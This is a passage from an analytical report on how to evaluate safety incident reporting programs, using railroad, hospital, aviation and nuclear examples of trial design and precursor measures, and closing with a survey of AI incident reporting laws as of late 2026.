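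Having few units limits the strength of the evidence, because there are few possible starting orders to draw from. If four yards start one at a time, there are 24 possible orders, so even if the program does nothing, there is a 1 in 24 chance (about 4 percent) of randomly drawing the order that makes it look best. With three yards, the chance is 1 in 6.

### Effects that build up slowly

The standard model assumes that a program reaches its full effect in the first period and stays there. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* that when this assumption is wrong, the estimate of θ is a weighted sum of the effects in the first, second and later periods after the start. The weights add up to 1, but some are negative.

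For the four groups of yards, their formula gives weights of 0.90, 0.30, −0.05 and −0.15, assuming that lasting differences between groups and chance variation within each year contribute equally to the variance. These are the results for some invented effects, in accidents prevented per million train-miles:

| Effect of the program | 1st year | 2nd year | 3rd year | 4th year | True average | Standard estimate |
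|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Growing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Growing after a year without effect | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| Fading | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.25 |

When a program's effect grows over time, the estimate is smaller than the effect in any single year. If such a program has no effect in its first year, it seems to cause accidents even though it prevents them. When the effect fades, for example because staff forget their training, the estimate is larger than the effect ever was.

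The cause is the "forbidden comparison" that also distorts studies of railroads that chose their own starting dates. In year 5, for example, the model compares group D, which has just started, with group A, which is still improving because of its program. Randomising the starting order does not correct this.

Assuming a constant effect can cause a large error in real trials. Kenny and colleagues reanalysed a study of 12 Australian hospital wards that withdrew some weekend services. They estimated that patients stayed about 12 percent longer after the withdrawal if the effect was constant, but about 26 percent longer on average if it could change over time. In their reanalysis of the Washington trial, the odds ratio for infection moved from 0.95, a slight benefit, to 1.17, a slight harm, though neither result was statistically significant.

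The effects of a reporting program are likely to grow over time, because employees have to trust the program before they report, and managers need reports before they can fix anything. Members of the review teams in the 2026 freight railroad pilot suspected that its planned 12 months were too short for employees to develop that trust. The Federal Railroad Administration explains that trust grows as employees see that colleagues who report are not disciplined and that the review teams make improvements. This is partly why the original C3RS pilots ran for five years. The railroad later extended the freight pilot to about 18 months, but only so that it would end when a pilot for a third group of workers did.

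If the railroad had started the program at the pilot's three terminals four months apart within the original 12 months, the last terminal would have had it for only four months. At C3RS Site 1, corrective actions did not begin until six months after the program did. Most of the comparisons in such a rollout would therefore have been between terminals without the program and terminals where it had barely begun to work.

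A Swedish trial of short team discussions at the end of hospital shifts may face the same difficulty. In *Effectiveness- and cost effectiveness of a structured method*, Lohela-Karlsson, Ersson and colleagues (2025) planned for at least four hospital units to start every four months, and for each to use the method for eight months. The main outcomes are sick leave and quality of care. In the researchers' theory, these are long-term results that follow from earlier changes in working conditions and safety culture.

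If the evaluator knows how fast the effect will grow, the model can allow for it. In Hussey and Hughes's example, a program reaches 50 percent of its full effect after one period, 80 percent after two and 100 percent after three, so the evaluator replaces the 1s in X_ij with 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Nobody knows these fractions for a reporting program, so it is safer to estimate a separate effect for each period since the start and then average them. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2026), in *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials*, found that this usually requires a sample 1.5 to 3 times as large, and sometimes much larger.

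Late effects are the hardest to estimate because few groups have the program for long before the study ends. In one design with eight steps, measuring the effect in the first period after a group started required 6 people per group in each period, and measuring it in the sixth period required 36. Extra data from before the first group started often helped considerably, but extra data from after the last group started added little. This is another reason to begin counting accidents well before a program starts.

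### HEADS-UP: seven wards in a convenient order

HEADS-UP was a stepped trial of a program similar to incident reporting. *Translating staff experience into organisational improvement* (Pannick, Athanasiou and colleagues, 2017) describes how teams on seven medical wards in two British hospitals held a short briefing every weekday about problems from the previous 24 hours and agreed how to solve each one or whom to tell about it. A doctor employed by the project took unresolved problems to managers and reported back to the wards.

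The wards started between December 2013 and February 2015. The researchers chose the order by asking senior staff when each ward would be ready. They did not randomise it because they thought it would be counterproductive to make wards start when their leaders could not support the program.

The main outcome was the share of patients who stayed in hospital more than 24 hours longer than the local average for similar patients. This is a measure of how well care is organised, and only indirectly a measure of harm. Among 11,445 admissions, the results were:

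| Comparison | Odds ratio for an excess stay | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Program against no program, unadjusted | 1.07 | 0.96 to 1.19 |
| Program against no program, adjusted | 1.32 | 1.10 to 1.58 |
| Months when wards used the program intensively, adjusted | 0.79 | 0.67 to 0.94 |

Before adjustment, 26.3 percent of admissions with the program had excess stays, compared with 26.0 percent without it. But the odds of an excess stay were falling by about 2 percent a month for other reasons, so later admissions should have had fewer excess stays. If the program months came ten months after the others on average, adjusting for this trend alone would raise an odds ratio of 1.07 to about 1.31. The adjusted analysis is by intention to treat, which means it counts every admission after a ward's start as a program admission, however well the ward carried out the program.

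The odds ratio of 0.79 comes from months of "high fidelity", when a ward held briefings on at least 75 percent of working days and recorded more than the median number of problems. The researchers had planned this analysis in advance, and concluded that the program helps when wards implement it well and may do harm when they do not. However, nobody assigned wards to high fidelity. A ward with enough staff and few emergencies has time both to hold briefings and to send patients home promptly, so staffing and workload may explain the result.

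Even if the program did nothing, differences between quiet and busy months could produce an odds ratio close to the one in the trial. Suppose excess stays make up 22 percent of admissions in quiet months and 30 percent in busy ones, with equal numbers of each. If wards achieve high fidelity in three-quarters of the quiet months and a quarter of the busy ones, the high-fidelity months will have 24 percent excess stays and the remaining program months 28 percent, which gives an odds ratio of 0.81.

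Pannick and colleagues reply that the same ward could have months with good implementation and months without it, so lasting differences between teams should matter less. This is correct, but changes within a ward from one month to the next could still affect the comparison. They adjusted for the number of admissions, which they acknowledge is an imperfect measure of workload. A fairer test of good implementation would randomly give some wards extra help with their briefings.

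The odds ratio of 1.32 is better evidence about the program as the wards used it, but not strong evidence of harm. Ward leaders influenced the starting order, one hospital was preparing for a merger, and the other was introducing electronic records. With only seven wards, a few local problems could have produced much of the difference.

Spillover also made the comparison less clear. When a briefing revealed a problem, the hospital sometimes sent help to wards that had not yet started the program. If those wards improved more than the ones that raised the problem, the program would look harmful, but the improvement would have to be large to explain the whole result. Keeping the groups separate may also have weakened the program by discouraging wards from sharing ideas.

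### Two trials that randomised who got the program

In a parallel trial, researchers choose some units at random to get the program, while the others go without it until the study ends. Two trials of programs built around incident reports used this design but measured different things.

Lawton, O'Hara and colleagues (2017), in *Can patient involvement improve patient safety?*, tested a program called PRASE on 33 wards in five British hospitals. Patients filled in a questionnaire about safety and could report incidents, and ward staff then met to plan improvements. The 17 program wards went through this process twice in a year. The researchers found no significant effect on the share of patients free of four kinds of harm (pressure ulcers, blood clots, falls, and urinary infections from catheters) or on the patients' own safety ratings.

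Both measures had problems. More than 90 percent of patients were already free of harm at the start, which left little room for improvement, as Buckley, Cocks and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *Outcomes to measure patient safety*. The harm measure also included harm that occurred before the patient reached the ward. Only about 3 percent of patients had a new harm. With about 25 patients on a ward and three monthly counts combined, each group would have had roughly 40 patients with a new harm at each stage of the study, too few to be reasonably sure of detecting even a halving. The patients' ratings were not an independent measure, because the same questionnaire was part of the program.

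The wards may also have carried out too little of the program for it to affect harm. Many struggled to bring staff together or carry out their plans, and only 4 of the 17 completed at least three-quarters of the program. Wards that completed more of it improved more, but this comparison has the same weakness as the one based on high-fidelity months in HEADS-UP.

Lawton and colleagues also used a method that keeps the benefit of randomisation. In its simplest form, it divides the difference between the randomised groups by the share of units in the program group that followed the program. If harm fell by 1 percentage point more in the program group, and 4 of its 17 wards followed the program, the estimated effect at those 4 wards is 4.25 percentage points. This assumes that the program had no effect at the other 13 wards.

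The French PRisM trial, described in *A multifaceted risk management program to improve the reporting rate* (Chaneliere, Buchet-Poyau and colleagues, 2024), measured reporting rather than harm. The researchers gave 35 primary care facilities a system for reporting incidents. Six months later, they randomly assigned 17 of the facilities to also receive online training, a local safety adviser and six meetings to analyse incidents.

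| | Reports in the 6 months before | Reports in the 15 months after | Change in the monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program facilities | 114 | 162 | −43% |
| Control facilities | 116 | 60 | −79% |

Without the control group, the program would seem to have reduced reporting by almost half. Reporting at the control facilities fell much further, so the program may have helped to sustain reporting where it was introduced. The researchers estimated that the program facilities reported 2.7 times as much as they would have without the program, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.84 to 11.0.

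The trial was less informative than its planners expected. They calculated that 35 facilities would give a 76 percent chance of detecting a doubling in reports. But reporting rates varied so much between facilities that the chance was only about 20 percent, judging by the width of the interval. Only 7 of the 17 program facilities held all six meetings, and 6 held none.

The fall at the control facilities is also hard to interpret. Staff may have reported long-standing problems when the system was new, or grown tired of filling in forms. Chaneliere and colleagues suggest that some may have lost interest on learning that they would not get the program. If so, randomisation lowered reporting in the control group and made the program look more effective.

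### Stepped or parallel?

Whether a stepped rollout needs fewer units, which is a common reason for choosing one, depends on how the effect develops. The table compares the four-step design for the rail yards with a parallel trial of the same length, in which half the yards start in year 2 and the others wait until after year 5. It uses Hussey and Hughes's model and the same assumption about variance as before. It gives the number of yards each design needs for the same precision, scaled so that the smallest is 100.

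| What the evaluator estimates | Stepped | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| An effect assumed to be constant | 100 | 125 |
| The average effect over four years, with no such assumption | 208 | 125 |
| The effect in the fourth year alone | 590 | 250 |

A stepped rollout is more efficient if the program works at once, but a parallel trial needs far fewer yards if the effect may grow. Kenny and colleagues also suggest considering a parallel trial when long-term effects matter most. Since reporting programs probably take years to reach their full effect, a parallel trial seems the better choice when enough units can start together. With very few units, the stepped design has the advantage of allowing more random assignments. Four yards can start one at a time in 24 orders, but there are only 6 ways to choose two of them for a parallel trial. Serious accidents are rare, so even a well-randomised study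 of a few railroads could take decades to detect an effect on them, whichever design it uses.

The usual ethical argument for a stepped rollout is that nobody misses out. This is a good argument when there is already evidence that the program works, as in Washington, where an earlier trial had randomised individual patients and found fewer persistent or repeat infections with the new treatment. But a parallel trial can also offer the program to the control group afterwards, as both PRASE and PRisM did in some form. If the program turns out to be useless or harmful, a parallel trial leaves half the units unaffected, whereas a stepped rollout commits every unit to it before the results are known.

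Practical limits often favour a stepped rollout. *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial* (2015) presents the design as a way to meet the need for evaluation within the constraints managers face. A regulator that can train only three review teams a year has to make some railroads wait anyway, and a lottery is a fair way to decide who goes first. After a disaster, political pressure to act everywhere may also make it impossible to leave half the industry without a program for several years.

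Local managers may still object to a random start date, as the HEADS-UP researchers feared. One compromise is to ask each unit which dates it could manage and draw lots among units that could start on the same dates. The evaluator then compares units only with others in the same draw. For C3RS, the lottery could include only railroads whose managers and unions had already signed an agreement to join.

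### Do safety programs need trials at all?

Some leading figures in patient safety have argued that waiting for trials is a mistake. The dispute began with *Making Health Care Safer* (2001), a US government report edited by Shojania, Duncan and colleagues, which reviewed the evidence for about 80 safety practices. It gave high ratings to specific clinical measures, such as those that prevent blood clots, and much lower ones to computerised prescribing and methods borrowed from aviation.

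Leape, Berwick and Bates (2002), in *What Practices Will Most Improve Safety?*, praised the report but objected to this way of setting priorities. They pointed out that aviation had become safe through hundreds of small changes to equipment, procedures and training, without a trial of each one. Shojania, Duncan and colleagues (2002), in *Safe but sound*, replied in the same issue of the journal and defended evidence-based principles in patient safety. They said that the clinical measures ranked higher because they had been studied more often and more rigorously.

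Leape and colleagues are right about many individual fixes. A railroad that learns of a damaged switch should repair it, because it is obvious how a damaged switch causes derailments and the repair is unlikely to do harm. A trial of each repair would be absurd, and most repairs prevent too few accidents for any trial to detect. PRASE and PRisM also show that a trial can take years and still leave the main question unanswered. If decision-makers treated every non-significant result as proof of failure, they would abandon some useful programs.

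The aviation example is weaker evidence for any particular program. When an industry makes hundreds of changes and becomes safer, at least some of them probably worked, but we can't tell which from the accident record. Reporting might have contributed a great deal or very little. Programs that seem sensible can also have less effect than expected, as the staggered start of Matching Michigan revealed.

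A trial is more worthwhile for a whole reporting program than for a single repair, because the program takes a great deal of staff time that could go to other safety work and its effect depends on a long chain of steps. The case for randomising is strongest when some units have to wait anyway, since drawing lots for the order then adds no delay overall. California's randomised workplace inspections show that a safety regulator can use a lottery in practice.

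## Can near misses, other precursors and completed fixes stand in for accidents?

Serious accidents are often too rare to show whether a reporting program worked, even when a lottery decides who gets it. Precursors, the events and conditions that raise the chance of an accident, are much more common. A railroad with 4 serious accidents a year may have several hundred near misses and other precursors, enough to detect a 30 percent fall with one year of data from before the program and one from after. Evaluators can also count the fixes a program completes. But a program can reduce precursors or complete many fixes without reducing accidents.

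C3RS relied on a link between precursors and accidents. NewVectors' *Literature Review to Inform C3RS Evaluation* describes an "accepted belief" in accident prevention that close calls are reliable signs of unsafe conditions and that reducing them will reduce accidents.

### When fewer precursors mean fewer accidents

Suppose every accident begins with one of several types of precursor. Then

expected accidents = Σ (number of precursors of type *i* × chance that one of them leads to an accident)

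If every type becomes 40 percent rarer and the chances stay the same, expected accidents also fall by 40 percent. A 40 percent fall in the total is less informative, because some types may fall while others rise. These are invented figures for a railroad in the year before a program and the year after:

| Type of precursor | Chance of an accident | Number of precursors | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
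| Minor speeding | 1 in 1,000 | 900 → 500 | 0.9 → 0.5 |
| Run-through switches | 1 in 100 | 90 → 80 | 0.9 → 0.8 |
| Trains entering track where people are working | 1 in 10 | 10 → 20 | 1.0 → 2.0 |
| Total | | 1,000 → 600 | 2.8 → 3.3 |

Precursors fall by 40 percent, but expected accidents rise by 18 percent, because ten more trains on occupied track add more expected accidents than 400 fewer cases of minor speeding remove. This could happen if, for example, the railroad responded to a large number of speeding reports by moving supervisors from track protection to speed checks.

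Counting each type separately would reveal the problem, but the chance that a precursor leads to an accident can also change. If all three types fell by 40 percent but each precursor became two-thirds more likely to end in an accident, perhaps because fewer experienced workers were there to catch mistakes, the railroad would be no safer. At C3RS Site 2, by contrast, faster repairs may have made each run-through switch less dangerous, a benefit that would not have shown up in a count of run-through switches.

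These chances are hard to estimate for the most dangerous precursors, because those are usually the rarest. In the example, ten years of pre-program records would contain only about 10 accidents on occupied track, so the estimated chance would typically be off by about 30 percent.

### Heinrich's triangle

The belief that near misses and accidents rise and fall together comes largely from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer. In 1931 he proposed that for every accident causing a major injury there are 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. People usually draw this as a triangle or pyramid with the major injury at the top. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes a later version with 600 unsafe acts, 30 near misses and 10 minor injuries for each major one. Many safety managers concluded that reducing the events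 at the base would reduce major injuries in proportion.

This doesn't follow, even if the ratio is correct on average. A ratio describes the mix of events at one time, and a safety program can change the mix. The railroad in the example had 357 precursors for each expected accident before its program and 182 afterwards.

Critics argue that minor and serious injuries often have different causes. *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) points out that deaths and serious injuries usually involve a large release of energy, as when someone falls from a height or a vehicle hits a worker on foot. Preventing cuts from hand tools does little to reduce these hazards. In the United States, the recorded injury rate kept falling after 2013 while deaths at work rose, which fits this view.

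In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) found no discernible association in 17 years of construction data between deaths and the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the usual measure of injuries at American companies. This is reason enough not to judge a company's risk of deaths by its injury rate, but it is weaker evidence that deaths and injuries have different causes. The rate is very noisy. By the paper's calculation, a company with one recordable injury in 200,000 working hours, or about 100 full-time workers for a year, could have a true rate anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66. Deaths are rarer still, so chance could hide a real association. The paper's figure of over 3 trillion working hours at ten companies is probably a mistake, because those companies would have needed about 88 million full-time workers.

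*Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* says that many industries use the triangle, and cites a statistical study of occupational accidents that supported it. The triangle probably works better for a single kind of hazard. Harmless slips on a roof have much the same causes as falls from it, so a decrease in slips is reasonable evidence of a decrease in falls.

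Bayona and colleagues tested a precursor closer to serious harm. At 31 utility and construction organisations, they measured the share of high-energy hazards that had a direct control, meaning one that still works when someone makes a mistake, such as a solid barrier. Organisations with a higher share had lower rates of serious injury and death over long periods. This measure is more promising than a count of minor injuries. However, organisations with fewer past injuries also tended to have better controls later, so well-run companies may do well on both measures. A stronger test would check whether deaths and serious injuries fall when an organisation improves its controls.

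### What medicine has learned about substitute outcomes

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when deaths or strokes take years to occur. They often measure a surrogate outcome, such as blood pressure, in place of the outcome that matters. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for deciding when this is valid. For a reporting program, with precursors as the surrogate, they would be:

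- The program changes the number of precursors.
- The program changes the number of accidents.
- Sites with more precursors tend to have more accidents.
- Among sites with the same number of precursors, those with the program have the same accident rate as those without it.

The last criterion means that precursors must account for the program's entire effect:

P(accidents | precursors, program) = P(accidents | precursors)

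The railroad in the example fails this test. In the old mix, 600 precursors would mean an expected 1.7 accidents a year, but with the program the same number means 3.3.

A precursor that predicts accidents is not necessarily a good substitute for them, but people who use precursors often check only whether they predict accidents. Heart attack survivors with certain irregular heartbeats were known to have a higher risk of death, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats but more than doubled the death rate. Of the 755 patients who took them, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo.

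Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A reporting program could produce it in several ways:

| How the paradox arises | Example on a railroad |
|---|---|
| The program does harm that the surrogate does not measure | Review meetings take experienced supervisors away from the yard |
| Something else causes both the surrogate and the accidents | Inexperienced crews cause both speeding and collisions, so reducing speeding alone prevents few collisions |
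| The surrogate improves mainly where it matters least | Minor speeding falls but more trains enter occupied track |

In the middle row, accidents would rise only if the program also caused some harm. Without that harm, the surrogate would exaggerate the program's benefit but not reverse the direction of its effect.

Checking Prentice's criteria requires accident data, but evaluators use precursors because those data are scarce. Medical researchers can pool many trials to see whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on patients. Very few evaluations of reporting programs have measured both precursors and harm well enough for a similar comparison.

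### Did airlines with more incidents have more deaths?

Barnett and Wang (2000), in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, tested whether minor events predict deaths on major US airlines. They measured the risk of death as the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it. To calculate this, they added up the fraction of passengers killed in each crash and divided by the total number of flights. A crash that killed everyone on board counted as 1, and one that killed a fifth of the passengers counted as 0.2.

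They then compared each airline's risk with its rate of nonfatal events from January 1990 to March 1996. If nonfatal events were a good substitute for deaths, the correlations would be strongly positive:

| Nonfatal events counted | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

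All the correlations were negative, so airlines with more nonfatal events had slightly lower death rates. The correlation was more negative when only serious accidents were counted, although one would expect serious accidents to be the most similar to fatal ones. From the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled at major US airlines, while the risk of death fell by two-thirds.

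Barnett and Wang concluded that nonfatal events do not help measure current safety, though safety professionals should still learn from them. The conclusion is sound for ranking airlines, because a traveller who avoided those with the most incidents would not have been any safer in those years. An airline may also report more incidents because it reports more carefully.

But these data can't show that incidents are unrelated to the underlying risk. There were few major airlines, and with ten, a correlation would have to be stronger than 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant. Fatal crashes were also so rare that the death rates were mostly luck. USAir's death rate was about five times that of its competitors from 1987 to 1996, but about a fifth of theirs in the decade before. Barnett and Wang found no significant difference in risk between the seven largest long-established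 airlines. If the airlines were about equally safe, there was no real difference for incident rates to predict. An airline that halved its incidents might still have reduced its risk of a crash.

### Weighting nuclear events by their danger

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids treating all precursors as equal. Its Accident Sequence Precursor program estimates how close each event came to damaging a reactor's core. A review committee recommended this kind of analysis in 1978, and the commission set up the program after the accident at Three Mile Island the following year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how it works:

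1. Nuclear plants report certain events to the commission. A national laboratory reviews the reports, usually 100 to 200 a year, and screens out about 85 percent of them.
2. For the events that need a detailed analysis, an analyst adjusts a computer model of the plant to match what happened. Equipment that failed in the event counts as failed, and the remaining safeguards keep their usual chance of failing.
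3. The model calculates the chance that the core would have been damaged. If the reactor shut down unexpectedly or lost outside power, this is the conditional core damage probability. If equipment was merely out of order, it is the increase in the chance of core damage over the time the fault lasted.
4. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

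Suppose a plant's chance of core damage is normally 1 in 100,000 a year and rises to 5 in 100,000 a year while a backup generator is broken. If the generator is broken for three months, the added chance is 4 in 100,000 × 0.25, or 1 in 100,000. If it is broken for a week, the added chance is less than 1 in a million, which is too small to count as a precursor.

At the Catawba 2 reactor in 1996, a storm cut off outside power while one emergency generator was unavailable, and operators took almost two and a half hours to restore emergency power. Analysts put the chance of core damage at 2 in 1,000. When events are weighted by that chance, this one counts as much as 2,000 events that barely qualify as precursors.

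According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), US plants had 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten years of the program. Two of them accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. Preventing half of the other 72 would have reduced the count by almost half but the risk by only about 18 percent. If the two largest were equally dangerous, preventing just one of them would have reduced the risk by about a third.

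A weighted total therefore measures danger better than a simple count, but it depends on few events, which is much of the problem precursors were supposed to solve. Neither measure showed a statistically significant trend over the decade. The commission took the absence of rising trends as a sign that its oversight and the plants' own risk management were effective. This is doubtful, because a flat trend could also mean that they made no difference, and a significance test with so few important events could miss a real increase.

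The weights also depend on the risk model, which has to include the ways an accident could develop, the chance that each safeguard fails, the chance that one cause disables several safeguards at once, and what operators could do to recover. Most of the commission's plant models leave out fires and floods inside the plant, so analysts assess these separately and more roughly. No US power reactor has suffered core damage since Three Mile Island, so there is little direct evidence to check the results against.

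Comparisons over time are also difficult because the commission keeps improving its models. It finished adding earthquakes in December 2017 and added high winds in 2020, so a broken pump could have received a higher weight in 2021 than in 2016 even if it was equally dangerous in both years. The evaluator should run old and new events through the same version of the model. If a reporting program improves how operators respond to failures, the results will not show this benefit unless someone also updates the model's estimates of operator performance.

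### Testing one fix at a time

Another way to get more data is to evaluate each corrective action separately. The evaluator records which report led to a fix, when and where the railroad completed it, and which kind of event should become rarer. Then the evaluator compares how often that kind of event recurs in places where the railroad fixed the hazard and in places where it left a similar hazard alone.

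Suppose employees report that crews cannot see the position of 60 switches clearly. The railroad can afford new indicators for only 30 of them this year, and draws lots to choose which. Sensors on all 60 switches, already in place before the program, record every time a train runs through one:

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 switches with new indicators | 90 | 36 | −60% |
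| 30 switches left alone | 90 | 72 | −20% |

Without the new indicators, the first group would probably also have had about 72 events, so the indicators prevented about 36, or half. In the Poisson model, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is 18 to 70 percent. We would learn almost nothing from a year of derailments at the same switches, because each group would have only about one.

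To estimate the effect on accidents, the evaluator multiplies the number of prevented events by the chance that each would have led to an accident:

accidents prevented = Σ (events prevented by each fix × chance of an accident per event)

If one run-through switch in 100 leads to a derailment, the indicators prevent about 0.36 derailments a year. The evaluator can add up the results for every fix to estimate their combined effect, as long as no prevented event is counted twice. The estimate still depends on knowing how likely such events are to lead to an accident, but the evaluator can show exactly how reports led to safer conditions.

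Managers usually start with the hazards that look worst, so without the lottery, regression to the mean would make the fixes look more effective than they were. The sensors matter because employees may report a hazard less often once they think it is fixed.

A railroad might also have made some fixes without the program. At the C3RS sites with data, the railroads already knew about 44 percent of the reported events. A fix that addressed one of those events may have worked well without being a benefit of C3RS.

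Testing one fix at a time also misses effects that are not limited to particular hazards. In the example, events fell by 20 percent at the switches that the railroad left alone. If part of that fall came from crews talking more openly about mistakes, the comparison subtracts a benefit of the program. It would also miss a harm if protection from discipline made some crews less careful at every switch. And it would leave out the benefit to other railroads that learned about the indicators and installed their own.

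Evaluators can therefore check the total reduction in accidents from individual fixes against a comparison of whole sites. If the fixes explain a 5 percent fall in accidents but the site improved by 40 percent more than its comparison group, then either the program worked mainly by changing how people behave or something else made the site safer.

### What C3RS railroads know about their fixes

Railroads in C3RS rarely keep the records that such an evaluation needs. Multer and colleagues classified 232 corrective actions from a list that participating railroads had chosen to share. Of these, 43.5 percent were administrative or organisational and only 15.5 percent were engineering changes. A finer breakdown shows 46 written communications, but only 19 modifications to equipment and 5 installations of new equipment. These counts suggest that many of the fixes were weak, but the categories do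 not show what happened after each fix. One well-placed sign might prevent more accidents than an expensive piece of equipment that addresses a rare hazard. The list also leaves out fixes that railroads did not share, and it does not show how many hazards they left unaddressed.

All but one of the railroads' review teams said they had no formal process for documenting corrective actions and tracking whether managers carried them out. Some teams checked informally. One watched for later reports of the same kind of event and asked employees what they thought of the fix. That is a sensible way for a team to decide whether to try something else, but it isn't an independent measure.

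The Federal Railroad Administration released software in March 2024 that lets teams record whether each action is approved, on hold or complete, and find similar earlier cases. The software will make it much easier to see which fixes were completed. To find out whether the fixes worked, a railroad would also have to record how often the hazard recurs, how much traffic there was, and what happened at similar places without the fix.

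Published examples of completed fixes are not a good substitute for accident data. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Risk Mitigation Success Stories* (2024) describes corrective actions that railroads have taken because of C3RS. It may give other railroads useful ideas, but it can't show how often fixes fail because it includes only successes.

### Better scores for hospital investigations

Regulators sometimes measure the quality of investigations instead of their results. In the Netherlands, hospitals must investigate serious incidents and send a report to the national health inspectorate. Since July 2013, inspectors have scored each report on 25 items, such as whether the investigators asked "why" often enough and whether the proposed actions address the causes they found. de Kam, Kok and colleagues (2020), in *How incident reporting systems can stimulate social and participative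 learning*, analysed the scores of 4,667 investigations from all 96 Dutch hospitals. They grouped 80 of the hospitals by their average score in the first year:

| Hospitals | Average score at the start | Average score in early 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20 | 58.6% | 88.8% |
| Middle 40 | 67.3% | 87.4% |
| Highest 20 | 79.8% | 90.0% |

The lowest group improved most, but some of this is probably regression to the mean. Regression cannot explain the rise in the average across all three groups, from about 68 to 88 percent. The reports did come closer to what inspectors wanted.

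de Kam and colleagues could not tell whether hospitals had become better at investigating or at writing reports. Hospitals knew the criteria, because the inspectorate had published a guideline based on them. The chair of one investigation committee said that the hospital added whatever the inspectorate asked for to its checklist, because it wanted to score 100 percent. Inspectors may also have become more generous over the years. The inspectorate could test for this by mixing old and new reports, removing the dates, and having inspectors score them again.

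Some items are more informative than others. A record in the report that investigators consulted the patient's family is fairly good evidence that they did, and interviews confirmed that this had become more common. But the score doesn't show whether investigators took the family's account seriously, and some admitted that they involved families mainly for the inspectorate.

An investigation can prevent an accident only if the hospital acts on it. Inspectors judged whether recommendations fitted the analysis, not whether they improved care. Hospitals struggled to keep track of recommendations, and one investigator described some that disappeared when a manager left. Several people also complained that so many investigations left too little time to learn from them. A hospital could therefore raise its score by putting more effort into reports and less into the changes they recommend.

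de Kam and colleagues object to judging reporting systems by whether the number of reported incidents falls, since more reports may reflect greater openness. They are right about reported incidents, but this is not an argument against measuring harm independently. They recommend that the inspectorate start asking how hospitals put solutions into practice. An evaluator could go further by choosing a random sample of recommendations, visiting the wards to see which ones staff had adopted, and reviewing patient records to find out whether the same kind of harm had become rarer.

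## How could an AI incident reporting system be evaluated?

AI incident reporting is new enough that regulators could still plan an evaluation before some of the main rules take effect. They would face the same difficulties as the evaluators of C3RS, and some would be worse because only a few companies build the most capable models and those companies replace them every few months. But regulators would also have an advantage over the C3RS evaluators. An AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks such as browsing the web or running code, can leave a detailed log of what it did, while railroads have no such record of everything a train crew does.

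### What exists in December 2026

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission asked for comments on its draft guidance in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The final guidance had still not appeared in July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that an amendment postponed the main rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Article 73 will therefore probably produce few reports before 2028.

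Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate reporting duty. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

California, New York and Illinois have also enacted reporting laws for frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A New York report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's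 internal use of a model (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

The US government has no comparable law. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a White House task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and then put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process. The practices that federal agencies published that month are voluntary.

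Several organisations collect reports of incidents from news stories and public submissions. They include the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD has also proposed a common reporting format. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the AI Incident Database has a leaderboard to encourage submissions. This helps coverage, but it also makes the number of recorded incidents depend partly on how many people want to be on the leaderboard.

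Much of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from the developers, who still decide how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). In September, OpenAI disclosed six incidents and began rolling out a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). That process alone could account for a later rise in OpenAI's disclosures.

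Most confidential schemes are still proposals. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) suggest letting companies periodically report anonymised, aggregated incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that proposed systems differ in their goals and that some of their design choices conflict.

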